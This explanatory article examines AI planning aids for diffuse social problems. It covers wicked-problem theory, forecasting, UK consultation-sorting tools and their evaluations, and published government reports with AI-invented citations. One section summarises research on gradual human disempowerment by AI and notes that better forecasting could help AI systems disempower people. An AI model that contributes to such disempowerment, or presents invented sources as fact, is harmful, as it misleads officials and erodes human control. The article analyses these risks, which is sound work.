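# Using AI tools to plan for large, diffuse social problems: what has been tried and where it fails

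## What makes a social problem large and diffuse, and what does planning for it involve?

A diffuse problem is a social problem whose causes, harms and possible remedies are spread across many people and institutions, with nobody in charge of the whole. Examples include climate adaptation, antibiotic resistance and the loss of jobs to automation. Governments have long planned for such problems with committees, statistics and outside experts. Some have recently added artificial intelligence (AI), hoping to take in more evidence than a team could read. A planning aid is an AI system that informs a plan while people make the decision. Most current planning aids use language models, which are AI systems that answer questions and write text.

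### Wicked problems

Much of the thinking about diffuse problems goes back to Horst Rittel, a professor of design at Berkeley, and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning there. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) contrasts "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, with "wicked" ones, and lists ten properties of wicked problems. Someone who solves an equation can show that the answer is right and then stop. Rittel and Webber argued that planners can do neither in social policy, and that the search for a scientific basis for it was bound to fail.

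The following case is invented. A region of two million people has 60,000 workers in call centres and clerical offices. If about half the residents have jobs, that is six workers in every hundred. The regional government must plan for AI taking over some of this work without knowing how much or how soon. It runs the training colleges, the buses and a small fund for business grants. The national government sets taxes and unemployment benefit, and each employer decides when to buy software.

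Nobody can say what this region's problem is without leaning towards a remedy. If jobs are disappearing because software has become cheap, a tax or a subsidy might slow the change. If employers were moving the work abroad anyway, software is a side issue. If clerks cannot fill vacancies elsewhere in the region, the answer is training, or perhaps better bus services. Rittel and Webber held that a wicked problem has many explanations, that each problem may be a symptom of another, and that the choice of explanation largely determines the solution.

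People also disagree about the goals. A trade union may want to keep the jobs, an employer to stay competitive, and a finance official to protect tax revenue. Rittel and Webber argued that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good by which a planner could judge these aims. On their view, people can judge a policy better or worse, but not correct or false.

Effects also arrive late. Employers may stop hiring years before they dismiss anyone, so unemployment could be among the last indicators to change. Rittel and Webber wrote that there is no immediate or ultimate test of a solution to a wicked problem, because its consequences keep coming. They also wrote that such a problem has no "stopping rule", meaning no point at which the planner can declare the work done. The region will go through this change only once, so the planner cannot try again. If a college closes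 in the wrong year, it does not get its teachers back when it reopens.

Diffuse problems have two further properties that are not among the ten. First, the harm is small for most of the people who bear it. Losing a post hurts a clerk badly, but the wider loss reaches each shop, landlord and town council in small amounts, and few of them have enough at stake to organise. Second, no one is in charge of the whole problem. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) lists weak or missing central authority as one of four marks of a "super wicked" problem. The others are that time is running out, that the people who want to solve the problem also cause it, and that governments put off painful measures even when they know that delay will hurt them, which the paper compares to the behaviour of smokers who know the risks. Its main case is climate change,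 where the deadline is physical and cannot be renegotiated. The invented region has no such deadline, but its authority is also divided.

Choosing a site for a hospital is a bounded problem by comparison. One health authority makes the decision. It can list the available plots, calculate travel times and building costs for each, and find out within a few years of opening whether patients arrive as expected. It can also learn from hospitals built in other regions. The difference is one of degree, since residents may still fight over the site, but more data does narrow the choice. For wicked problems, according to the LSE Impact Blog's *After half a century of 'wicked' policy problems* (2022), more data cannot directly settle a partisan divide, because people differ in values and interests as well as in what they know.

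The concept of wicked problems has critics. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject it outright and argue that policy researchers already had better ways to describe public problems. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos argue that the ten properties are so vague that either every social problem or almost none counts as wicked, depending on how strictly they are read. They also argue that Rittel and Webber mistook a crude picture of 1960s engineering for science as a whole, and so dismissed the social sciences too early. Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes.

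These objections weaken the case for "wicked" as a category more than the case for its individual properties, and Peters and Tarpey themselves think that single attributes can still help people understand a problem. The complaint about social science also matters in practice. Arrhenius and Roussos point to the field experiments on poverty for which Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics. The invented region could run a similar trial, giving training vouchers to 500 randomly chosen clerks and comparing them with 500 others. Planners would learn whether vouchers help those clerks, but not what happens when 20,000 people retrain in the same two years and apply for the same jobs. Diffuse problems often contain bounded ones, and a planner can solve several of those and still not know what to do about the whole.

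### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) describes three rounds of training, first on text taken mostly from the internet, then on smaller collections that suit particular tasks, and last on human preferences and safety requirements. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The selection is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. The answers will also mostly lack whatever is missing from the training text.

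Fourie and colleagues compare a language model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation of a text instead of an exact number. That is a good reason to check the model's output, but it is little evidence of how much a model can do, which only tests can settle.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out several steps by itself, such as searching, calculating and writing. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, written in early 2025 by the Institute for Government, a British think tank, gives the example of an agent that searches the internet for good information on benefits reform and uses it to write a first draft of advice to a minister. The paper described such tools as still in the future, but they are now ordinary products.

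### The stages of planning

Planning manuals divide the work into stages. The idea owes much to Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist who in 1956 named seven functions that every government performs, from gathering intelligence to ending a policy. According to Weible, Cairney and Yordy (2022) in *A Diamond in the Rough*, the functions did not have to come in any order, and later writers, with some help from Lasswell, turned them into the textbook "policy cycle". Critics object that the cycle describes real policymaking badly and explains nothing about causes. Wyatt, in *Policy cycle models*, accepts that many scholars now reject it as too simple but still finds it a useful guide for people who manage policy. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, uses four stages and warns that they overlap, repeat and are sometimes skipped.

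The eight stages below are in logical order, but a real plan would go through some of them several times. Diffuse problems make this repetition more likely, because planners often find out what the problem is only by trying solutions.

Framing means deciding what the problem is, where it ends and whose losses count. British officials who follow *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing spending proposals, write down why the government needs to act, how the proposal would bring about its results, which measurable objectives it serves, and what would happen without it ("business as usual"). In the region, someone has to choose whether to define the problem as "too few jobs for clerks" or "too little tax revenue". A language model can propose a dozen framings in a minute, and other AI tools can detect emerging topics in news and public data, a use that the OECD describes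 in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*. The risk is that officials accept the framing in a model's draft without noticing that it involves a choice. The Institute for Government warns that a model's first draft may rank some political principles above others, and that an official who fails to look for this will pass the ranking on to the minister.

The region's planners next gather evidence. They need employment records, studies of earlier waves of automation, and some idea of what local employers intend. An AI tool could do much of the reading. The uses Fourie and colleagues list include searching more text than a team could cover, comparing large sets of documents, and producing a first joint summary for experts to question. The characteristic error is hallucination, in which the tool presents invented content, such as a nonexistent source, as fact.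 Hallucinations are hard to catch because the false passages are as fluent as the true ones, and a reader often needs to know the field to spot them. Tools also cannot find evidence that nobody has written down. For example, a call-centre manager may know which contracts will lapse next spring and tell only a person she trusts.

Forecasting assigns probabilities to possible events. An AI system could produce hundreds of forecasts and revise them daily. Whether planners should trust them depends first on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them occur. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and a one-time change provides very few. Planners therefore have to judge a forecaster on other questions and assume that its skill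 carries over.

They also have to know which kind of forecast they are reading. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given that some event, such as the adoption of a policy, is observed. A causal forecast gives the probability of the outcome if somebody imposed the policy and left other conditions unchanged. The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose that fast and slow automation are equally likely in the region, and that the government has an 80% chance of launching a retraining scheme if automation is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Suppose also that the scheme lowers the chance of high unemployment in both cases, from 70% to 50% under fast automation and from 20% to 10% under slow automation.

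| Probability of high unemployment | With the scheme | Without the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | 42% | 30% |
| Causal forecast | 30% | 45% |

If the scheme starts, an observer should infer that automation is probably fast, so the conditional forecast is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If it doesn't start, automation is probably slow, and the forecast is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20%, or 30%. A minister who read the difference as the effect of the scheme would think it raised the risk, and would cancel a scheme that works. A planner choosing a policy needs the causal forecasts, which keep the odds of fast automation at one half with or without the scheme, and put the risk at 30% with it and 45% without it.

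When experts cannot agree on probabilities, planners turn to scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test a plan rather than to forecast. For example, in one scenario, half of a region's call-centre jobs might disappear within three years. In another, employers might keep their staff but cut hours, so that the official unemployment figure barely changes. A plan built around payments to people who have lost their jobs would not help the workers in the second scenario, and it is better to discover this before carrying out the plan. A language model can write as many of these scenarios as planners want, at any length.

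The UK government's guide sets out a fairly strict routine for comparing options. Officials draw up a long list, remove the options that fail to meet the objectives, and analyse the rest in detail, where possible by putting social costs and benefits into money. Business as usual always stays on the short list as the benchmark. Officials correct for the known tendency to be too optimistic, and they work out how far a key assumption would have to shift before an option was no longer worth its cost. AI tools could lengthen the list, do the calculations and run a policy simulation, a computer model in which simulated people or institutions react to each option. They cannot make the list complete, because on Rittel and Webber's account a wicked problem has no countable set of solutions. The Institute for Government says that language models tend to give standard answers unless the user pushes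 for something else.

Consulting brings in the people the plan will affect. The region might receive 15,000 written comments, and software can group them by topic, pick out unusual ones and summarise the rest. AI tools can also help participants look for common ground. Medaglia warns that such systems may give too much weight to people who are comfortable online. In the region, that could mean hearing more from software firms than from clerks in their late fifties.

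A planning aid, by definition, leaves the decision stage to people. A system could rank the options and even recommend one, but Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for every decision to which a model contributes. This is harder for a diffuse problem because the decisions are split among different people. The regional government can decide about its colleges and buses, but others decide benefit rules, taxes and the timing of dismissals, so it can only request the parts of a plan that depend on them.

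The last stage is monitoring whether the plan is being carried out, whether it works, and whether its assumptions still hold. AI tools could track job advertisements, benefit claims and company announcements week by week and alert officials when trends change. The British government's handbook on evaluation now includes advice on the responsible use of AI in social research, according to the Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). Faster data does not by itself show what caused a change. If clerical employment in the region falls by 8,000 in two years, officials will know within weeks, but to tell whether the retraining scheme made any difference, they would still need to estimate how many jobs would have been lost without it.

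## Why do some people want AI to help plan for such problems?

Some of the people interested in AI planning aids work on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) make the case for such tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI. They consider rapid AI progress the greatest source of existential risk today, and argue that certain AI tools could help people deal with it. Most of their reasoning would apply equally to antibiotic resistance or lost clerical jobs.

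### The case for building tools early

The argument starts with how institutions go wrong. People cope better with new challenges if they see them coming, and groups often miss results that would benefit everyone because each member follows its own incentives. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, which Qureshi wrote in September 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a group that gives careers advice to people who want to do good, makes much the same diagnosis. Sometimes institutions misread the facts or fail to predict trouble. At other times they know about a problem but do too little or fail to coordinate, as when governments ignored climate scientists for decades. Both kinds of error could occur in the invented region with 60,000 call-centre and clerical workers. Its planners might underestimate how fast employers will automate, or they might judge the speed correctly while two towns each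 wait for the other to pay for a training college.

The next step is that AI tools could reduce both kinds of error. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the promising ones into three groups:

- Epistemic tools help people find out what is true and what is likely to happen. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and aids to moral reasoning.
- Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. Negotiation software could search for deals using information that neither side wants to show the other, and monitoring systems could check that the parties to a treaty comply.
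- Risk-targeted tools deal with particular threats, for example by automating research on AI safety or by screening orders for dangerous pathogens.

Epistemic and coordination tools could be useful for almost any diffuse problem, although a better forecast will not help a government that lacks the will to act on it. Risk-targeted tools mostly help carry out existing plans.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people can make these tools arrive sooner. Developers could collect data sets of past mistakes in decision-making, write tests that score a negotiation tool, or build software around an existing model to suit it to one task. They could also persuade AI companies to set aside computing power, and make the tools easier to use and trust. These efforts may bring products with obvious buyers forward by a few weeks or months, and neglected ones by many months or even years, though a gain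 of decades is unlikely.

Qureshi supports this step with the COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived in late 2020 although researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s. The example shows that a technology can exist for years before its main use, but it is weaker evidence that someone could have shortened the delay, since nobody could have made the vaccines before the virus appeared.

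The final step in the argument is that even a few months could matter. When AI is improving quickly, a tool that lags a few months behind the best models may be much less capable than one that keeps up. Gaining a few months could also mean that a protective technology arrives before the dangerous one it is meant to guard against.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a treaty-monitoring tool could arrive up to twelve months before or after a dangerous AI capability, with every gap in that range equally likely. Bringing the tool forward by three months would have a one in eight chance (3 months out of 24) of changing which arrives first. If the gap could be up to three years either way, the chance would fall to one in 24. So the argument is strongest where a danger and its safeguard are likely to arrive close together, and someone has to predict which pairs those are.

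Forethought also has a practical reason to prefer speeding up useful tools to slowing down dangerous ones. According to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), anyone can start building a useful tool without permission, but if one developer holds back from building a dangerous one, a competitor may build it instead.

### Three planning tools in outline

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) made the ideas more concrete. The series describes 19 possible technologies, three of which are planning aids listed under the heading "strategic awareness".

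One use of AI is forecasting on demand. A user types a loose question, such as "Will our call centres survive?", and the system turns it into several precise ones, such as whether fewer than 40,000 people will work in the region's call centres and clerical offices at the end of 2029. For each, it looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for other relevant information and produces a probability. It then explains the answers and how the precise questions differ from what the user had in mind. Developers can eventually check the forecasts against events, then score the system and train it on its record. But Forethought acknowledges that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions.

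Scenario planning on demand would work more like a role-playing game. The user describes a situation and a proposed action. Language models play the main actors, another model acts as "game master" and determines the results of their decisions, and the system repeats the game hundreds of times. It reports how often each outcome occurred and where a small change would have altered the result. These counts depend on what the models tend to write, so if unemployment soars in 300 of 400 runs, that is not yet a 75% forecast. A bias in the game master would affect every run, and nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. An experienced scenario planner also objected, in a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, that doing the exercise is often more valuable than its output.

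The remaining tool would help people understand current events by automating open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. Journalists and intelligence agencies now do this slowly and at some cost. The tool would keep a database on organisations and people, compare each news story with it, and report the likely motives behind an announcement. If an employer in the region announced a "review of working methods", the tool might find the employer's recent software purchases and what followed a similar review elsewhere, then offer several explanations with the evidence for each.

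Such a tool would miss whatever the employer keeps private and would give employers a reason to publish more selectively. It could also present a guess about motives as a finding. Forethought thinks public information leaves enough room for improvement to make the tool worthwhile, but says it is not confident of this.

All three would probably need a lot of computing power and take time to use well. Forethought therefore expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, with the public benefiting through them. A person or team in each organisation would have to risk their reputation and budget to adopt the tool.

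### A few hundred people or a third of the field

Forethought and 80,000 Hours share most of this argument but recommend different amounts of effort. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on speeding up useful AI applications now, and that more than half could reasonably do so later. Qureshi, whose profile draws heavily on their paper, would like a few hundred more people to work in the area and notes that Forethought is more optimistic.

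The two figures differ partly in scope. Forethought's 30% includes people working on risk-targeted tools, such as those trying to automate AI safety research. Qureshi leaves these tools out because 80,000 Hours treats them under other problems. The figures also use different units, a percentage and a headcount. If 1,000 people worked on existential risk, 30% of them would be 300, which is also "a few hundred".

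People still disagree about how much is already known. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect AI to do a growing share of all important work, so people who shape it now will direct far more labour than their own. They add that many people can build tools side by side, whereas in politics they would compete for a few positions of influence. Qureshi sees an immature field with few jobs, where some projects will achieve little and others may do harm. A careers adviser has to consider what happens to the person who takes the advice, and this work suits people who can found a project and tolerate a lot of uncertainty. On that view, a small group should find out what works before many more join. Both figures are judgements, not calculations of how much an extra person would achieve.

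### Gradual disempowerment

Such tools could help people plan for a problem that AI itself may create. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system rebels or seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people, and the researchers think this dependence matters more than it appears to. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

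If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Clerks' wages now supply part of the region's tax revenue, so the government has a financial reason to keep them healthy and employable. A government that relied mainly on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

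Losses in one area can spread to others. A company that profits from replacing people can spend some of that profit lobbying for rules that let it replace more. Remedies can also shift the problem. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they have an income but rely on a government that no longer needs them.

This problem is almost entirely diffuse. Each employer or ministry that adopts AI may have a good reason, and the harm comes from their combined choices. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They suggest measuring human influence, limiting AI's role through regulation and taxes, strengthening democratic control, and studying how to keep whole societies in line with human interests. They expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries and companies that ignore them would gain an advantage. They also suggest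 forecasting and bargaining tools, and AI delegates that would argue for a person's interests.

A forecasting system has no clear quantity to predict until researchers agree on how to measure a gradual loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of the concept, and warns that people might not detect such a loss until they had ceded authority. The idea that people could lose control gradually is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind, and 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes their likelihood as very uncertain.

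In the most hopeful view, aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, would help solve the problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose control and would have strong reason to stop. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so they might be able to coordinate. Because the process is slow, people could study it as it unfolds and respond with better tools than they have today. The essay rates a scenario in which alignment is solved but all humans are still disempowered as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

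That estimate is only partly reassuring, because the essay accepts that most people could lose influence to a small elite, and truthful advice to the elite would not necessarily help anyone else. Giving everyone an AI representative might help more people, but *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an essay by one of the original paper's authors, argues that it would help only at the margin. Companies and states would have representatives too, with more computing power and a single set of goals, while millions of personal ones would struggle to act together. This essay concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

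Much therefore depends on whether groups cooperate more easily when they all have better advisers. The research group behind the disempowerment paper tried to study this by having AI systems of different strengths bargain with each other, but scaled the work back for lack of money.

### Markets, acceleration and power

Building these tools may not take a special effort, because accurate forecasts are worth money and companies may produce them anyway. Forethought accepts that market forces could cancel out an early lead, perhaps within a year or two, and that new AI models could make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to older translation software. In that case, a head start matters only if it comes at a crucial time or leads to further progress. This is a reason to work on tools with few paying customers, and on durable inputs such as good data sets rather than software built for one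 model.

Many useful forecasts about diffuse problems probably go unmade. An investment fund will pay for a forecast of a call-centre company's profits, but few people would pay for a forecast of what happens to the clerks, because each person bears only a small share of the wider loss.

A more serious worry is that the work will speed up dangerous AI. Qureshi replies that any extra excitement or investment would be tiny beside the billions already going into general AI systems, and recommends choosing safer projects, such as fact-checkers. Forethought makes a similar point about negotiation tools, saying that they contribute little to general AI progress and might draw talented people away from it. This reply is less convincing for forecasting. Qureshi concedes that better forecasting might make AI systems better at planning, which could help them disempower people. In the treaty example,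 if the work that brought the tool forward by three months also brought the danger forward by one, the chance of changing which came first would fall from one in eight to one in twelve, and everyone would have a month less to prepare.

The tools could also strengthen groups that are already powerful. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools might help "small cliques" gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could enable extortion or lock in choices that people later regret. Qureshi answers that truly malicious people are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation. That may be true, but a group can gain at others' expense without being malicious. A large employer that could simulate a thousand rounds of pay talks would have an advantage over a union that could afford only ten, even if both negotiated honestly.

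Qureshi's other answer, wide access, addresses this more directly, though achieving it may take deliberate effort. Even equal access to the software may not be enough. Forethought points out that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest users will have the best foresight and could use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. The regional government could buy the union a licence, but it would also have to decide how much computing time to pay for.

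## What have governments used AI for in policy work, and what went wrong?

The best-measured use of AI in policy work is sorting public comments. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials have to read them, list the themes and record which themes each person raised. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the government, built a tool called Consult to do most of this work. Consult belongs to a set of tools called Humphrey, which has also included Redbox, for summarising and drafting, and Parlex, for planning how to get a bill through Parliament.

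### Sorting public comments

Consult first proposes a list of themes based on all the responses to a question. Officials then merge, reword, add or delete themes. Finally, a language model labels each response in turn with the themes that apply. If the invented region asked residents what to do about disappearing clerical jobs, the themes might include "better buses", "retraining" and "tax the software".

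Evaluators compare the tool's labels with a person's and calculate an F1 score, which runs from 0 (no labels in common) to 1 (identical labels). The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the tool's labels that the person also chose, and recall, the share of the person's labels that the tool also chose. Suppose a person gives a response three labels, and the tool chooses two of them and no others. Precision is 1, recall is two thirds, and the F1 score is 0.8. Evaluators average the scores over all the responses.

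*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes Consult's first test on a live consultation, which concerned Scottish plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger test that followed, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation about disability benefits. The Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, and tested it in two ways, both reported in its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

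| Test | Did reviewers see the tool's labels first? | F1 score, tool against people |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, 11 questions that people had already analysed | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool, seven questions in live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

People who check a tool's labels may leave doubtful ones unchanged, so tests that show them those labels first probably score the tool too high. The transport tool's two scores are consistent with this, although the tests used different questions and the department improved the tool during the live trials. The lower score is the safer guide to how closely the tool matches a person working alone.

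The Incubator for AI makes a stronger claim for Consult, that it is at least as good as a human process. The evaluators drew this conclusion from the benefits test, in which Consult's labels were closer to a reviewer's (0.816) than two reviewers' labels were to each other (0.710). The test cannot support that conclusion, because both reviewers in each pair started from Consult's labels and edited them. Two people who correct the same draft in different places will end up further from each other than from the draft. In the main phase, reviewers left 73% of responses unchanged. If two reviewers each did that independently, only 53% of responses would be left unchanged by both (0.73 × 0.73).

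The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and policy staff revised the themes in between. Changing phase could affect the score a lot. On responses submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers in the first phase, slightly below the reviewers' agreement with each other. In the second phase it scored 0.86.

The Department for Transport has better evidence on this point. On some questions, two or more researchers had labelled the same responses, and the tool generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. Small disagreements also matter less than one might think from the scores, because ministers mostly want to know which concerns came up most often. In the benefits test, correcting Consult's labels moved themes by an average of only half a place in the ranking.

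The tools are weaker at identifying themes missing from the list. In the Scottish test, Consult could label a response "Other" if it raised a point that no theme covered. Consult used this label 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or a way to file negative comments, but others marked new themes that Consult had not recognised. Reviewers later said that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first list, but the tool dropped them when it shortened the list. When the transport tool drew up themes without human help, it found 124 of the 165 that researchers had found. About half of the tool's themes matched none of the researchers' themes, and the evaluation could not establish whether these were real themes that the researchers had overlooked, trivial ones or inventions.

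For a diffuse problem, a rare comment may be the most useful one. If one call-centre manager writes that three large contracts will lapse next spring, that could be more useful to the region's planners than 4,000 requests for better buses, but a count of themes would rank it last. The transport tool therefore also lists rare themes, and the department advises officials to spend their time checking the themes and reading responses. It treats checking individual labels as optional. The counts also can't be read as an opinion poll, because people choose whether to respond and can now use AI to write comments in bulk.

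AI tools have saved governments a lot of time in analysing consultation responses. In a pilot in Cambridge, a tool called PlanAI cut the analysis of planning comments from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Another tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, according to the government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. At less than two seconds per response, they can only have checked a sample, as the Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* confirms. The commission's staff also read the responses from stakeholders in detail.

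The press release adds that Consult's results matched at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because it could match either group while the groups could match only each other. The F1 scores in the same document are closer, at 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against each group and 0.74 between the groups.

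Sorting is only part of a consultation, so the total saving is smaller than these examples suggest. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50–70% of the time and cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation, and that using it everywhere would be worth £1.5–4 million a year. Highways Magazine points out that this is "opportunity cost", meaning staff would have time for other work but the department would not necessarily spend less.

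There is less evidence that the tools improve quality. The transport tool is an improvement in that it processes every response, whereas human teams sometimes analyse only a sample of a large consultation. But the evaluations measure how closely the tools' output matches people's, not whether any policy was better as a result.

### Drafting advice and law

Redbox was a more general assistant that could summarise long documents and draft briefing notes. At its peak, 5,330 officials used it. The government has stopped developing it because Microsoft and other companies now build similar assistants into software that officials already have. Singapore's officials use a comparable tool, Pair Chat, and also Ideathon, which suggests ideas and lets the user adjust how creative the suggestions are.

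The available measures of such assistants are mostly numbers of users and hours saved. The British government cites a trial of Microsoft's Copilot with an estimated saving of two weeks a year for each official. These figures don't measure the quality of the work. A briefing that reaches a minister a day earlier may be a worse one, and briefings are harder to score than a set of labels.

The Institute for Government warns that if junior officials stop gathering and summarising evidence, fewer senior officials will later know enough to spot a language model's mistakes. Junior officials have traditionally learned a subject through these tasks, which are the ones language models do fastest. The institute suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff while the civil service tries other ways to train them, such as apprenticeships or postings to front-line services.

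Some governments have applied AI to the law itself. In 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office created by President Trump, built a tool to pick out federal regulations for repeal. The same year, the United Arab Emirates announced that AI would help draft and amend its laws. Both governments presented these projects largely as ways to work faster.

Mistakes in this work could do more harm than a mislabelled comment. A tool that recommends repealing a rule has to determine whether a statute requires the rule, and a wrong answer could lead to the repeal of a protection that the legislature ordered. Whether a language model can do this depends partly on the narrower skill of identifying exactly what a document supports.

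### Tests of reading and calculation

RAND, an American research institute, tested that skill on its own publications. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to judge how faithful a set of claims was to the policy reports they described. The researchers first had AI write the claims, but it struggled to produce complex ones, and experts had to correct or rework many of them.

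The systems had to place each claim in one of six categories, which separated, for example, partly inaccurate claims from unsupported ones, and inferences from matters on which opinions conflict. They chose correctly for 48–54% of the claims. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, but always choosing the most common category could score higher. If a third of the claims belonged to one category, for example, choosing it every time would score 33%.

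The difference between a true claim and a partly true one matters in policy work. Suppose a study finds that retraining helped clerks under 40 find new jobs but had no clear effect on older clerks. If a region's AI tool marked the claim "retraining helps clerks find work" as true rather than partly true, planners might spend most of their budget on people whom retraining does not help.

RAND tested basic configurations and recommends trying newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026, but they are better evidence that an organisation should test a system on its own kind of documents before relying on it.

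Policy work also needs statistics. *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026) describes a test that Mathematica, an American policy research company, ran using records from the US Census Bureau's largest household survey. The company wrote 35 tasks with known answers. Some required facts about the population, such as the number of people in a group. Others required estimating the effect of one thing on another with standard methods of causal inference.

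Even the descriptive tasks are easy to get wrong. Each person in the survey represents a certain number of people in the population. If one clerk represents 60 people and another represents 140, a model that counts each clerk once will get the totals wrong.

Mathematica tested the models on every task both with and without the ability to open the data and run code. Without the data, many errors were large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion. With data and code, the models got 75–92% of the descriptive tasks right, and their scores on the causal tasks varied more widely. ChatGPT 5.1, which newer models have since replaced, answered every causal task correctly but not every descriptive one. The exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only 35 tasks, so a single answer changes a score by about three points or more.

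A model can answer a causal task correctly by calculating what the method requires, even if the method doesn't suit the problem. The difficulty with a voucher trial in the invented region was whether the method suited the problem.

Nigenda and colleagues also found that all the models did worse when the data had vague labels or poor documentation. Such data is likely to be common in diffuse problems, where the records come from many organisations. One college may count a student as "retrained" on enrolment and another only after an exam. If both use the same column name, a model may add the two counts together.

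Few other tests would help a government choose a tool. For *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues used an AI-assisted process to review 1,304 papers on tests of AI agents. They looked for tests that set realistic, interdependent public-sector tasks and measured cost and fairness as well as accuracy. None met all their criteria. In *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, Yang and Zhu (2026) use two cases from their own work to argue that high scores can also hide bad reasoning.

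### Invented sources

The most public failures have been much simpler than the errors in these tests. In at least six cases since 2025, governments or their advisers published documents citing work that did not exist or that other people had published elsewhere. The news site iAfrica describes most of these cases.

In May 2025, the Trump administration published a report on children's health under the slogan "Make America Healthy Again". The news site NOTUS found that some of the studies the report cited did not exist. The Washington Post then found that some of its web links contained a tag that ChatGPT often leaves behind. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the report within hours. It did not admit that anyone had used AI, so the tag remains the main evidence that someone did.

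Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 for a report in which academics noticed false references and invented quotations. The Australian Financial Review published their concerns in August 2025. In September Deloitte admitted to the government that generative AI had caused errors in the footnotes and reference list. The firm issued a corrected version and repaid part of the fee.

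Two months later The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found false references in a 526-page report on health care that Deloitte had written for the provincial government. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, which it corrected. The Canadian government has since changed its standard request for proposals to require bidders to disclose every intended use of AI.

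ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 reports contained sources invented by AI. The magazine Der Spiegel reported that researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, had checked an ENISA report on security threats and found that 26 of its 492 footnotes were wrong.

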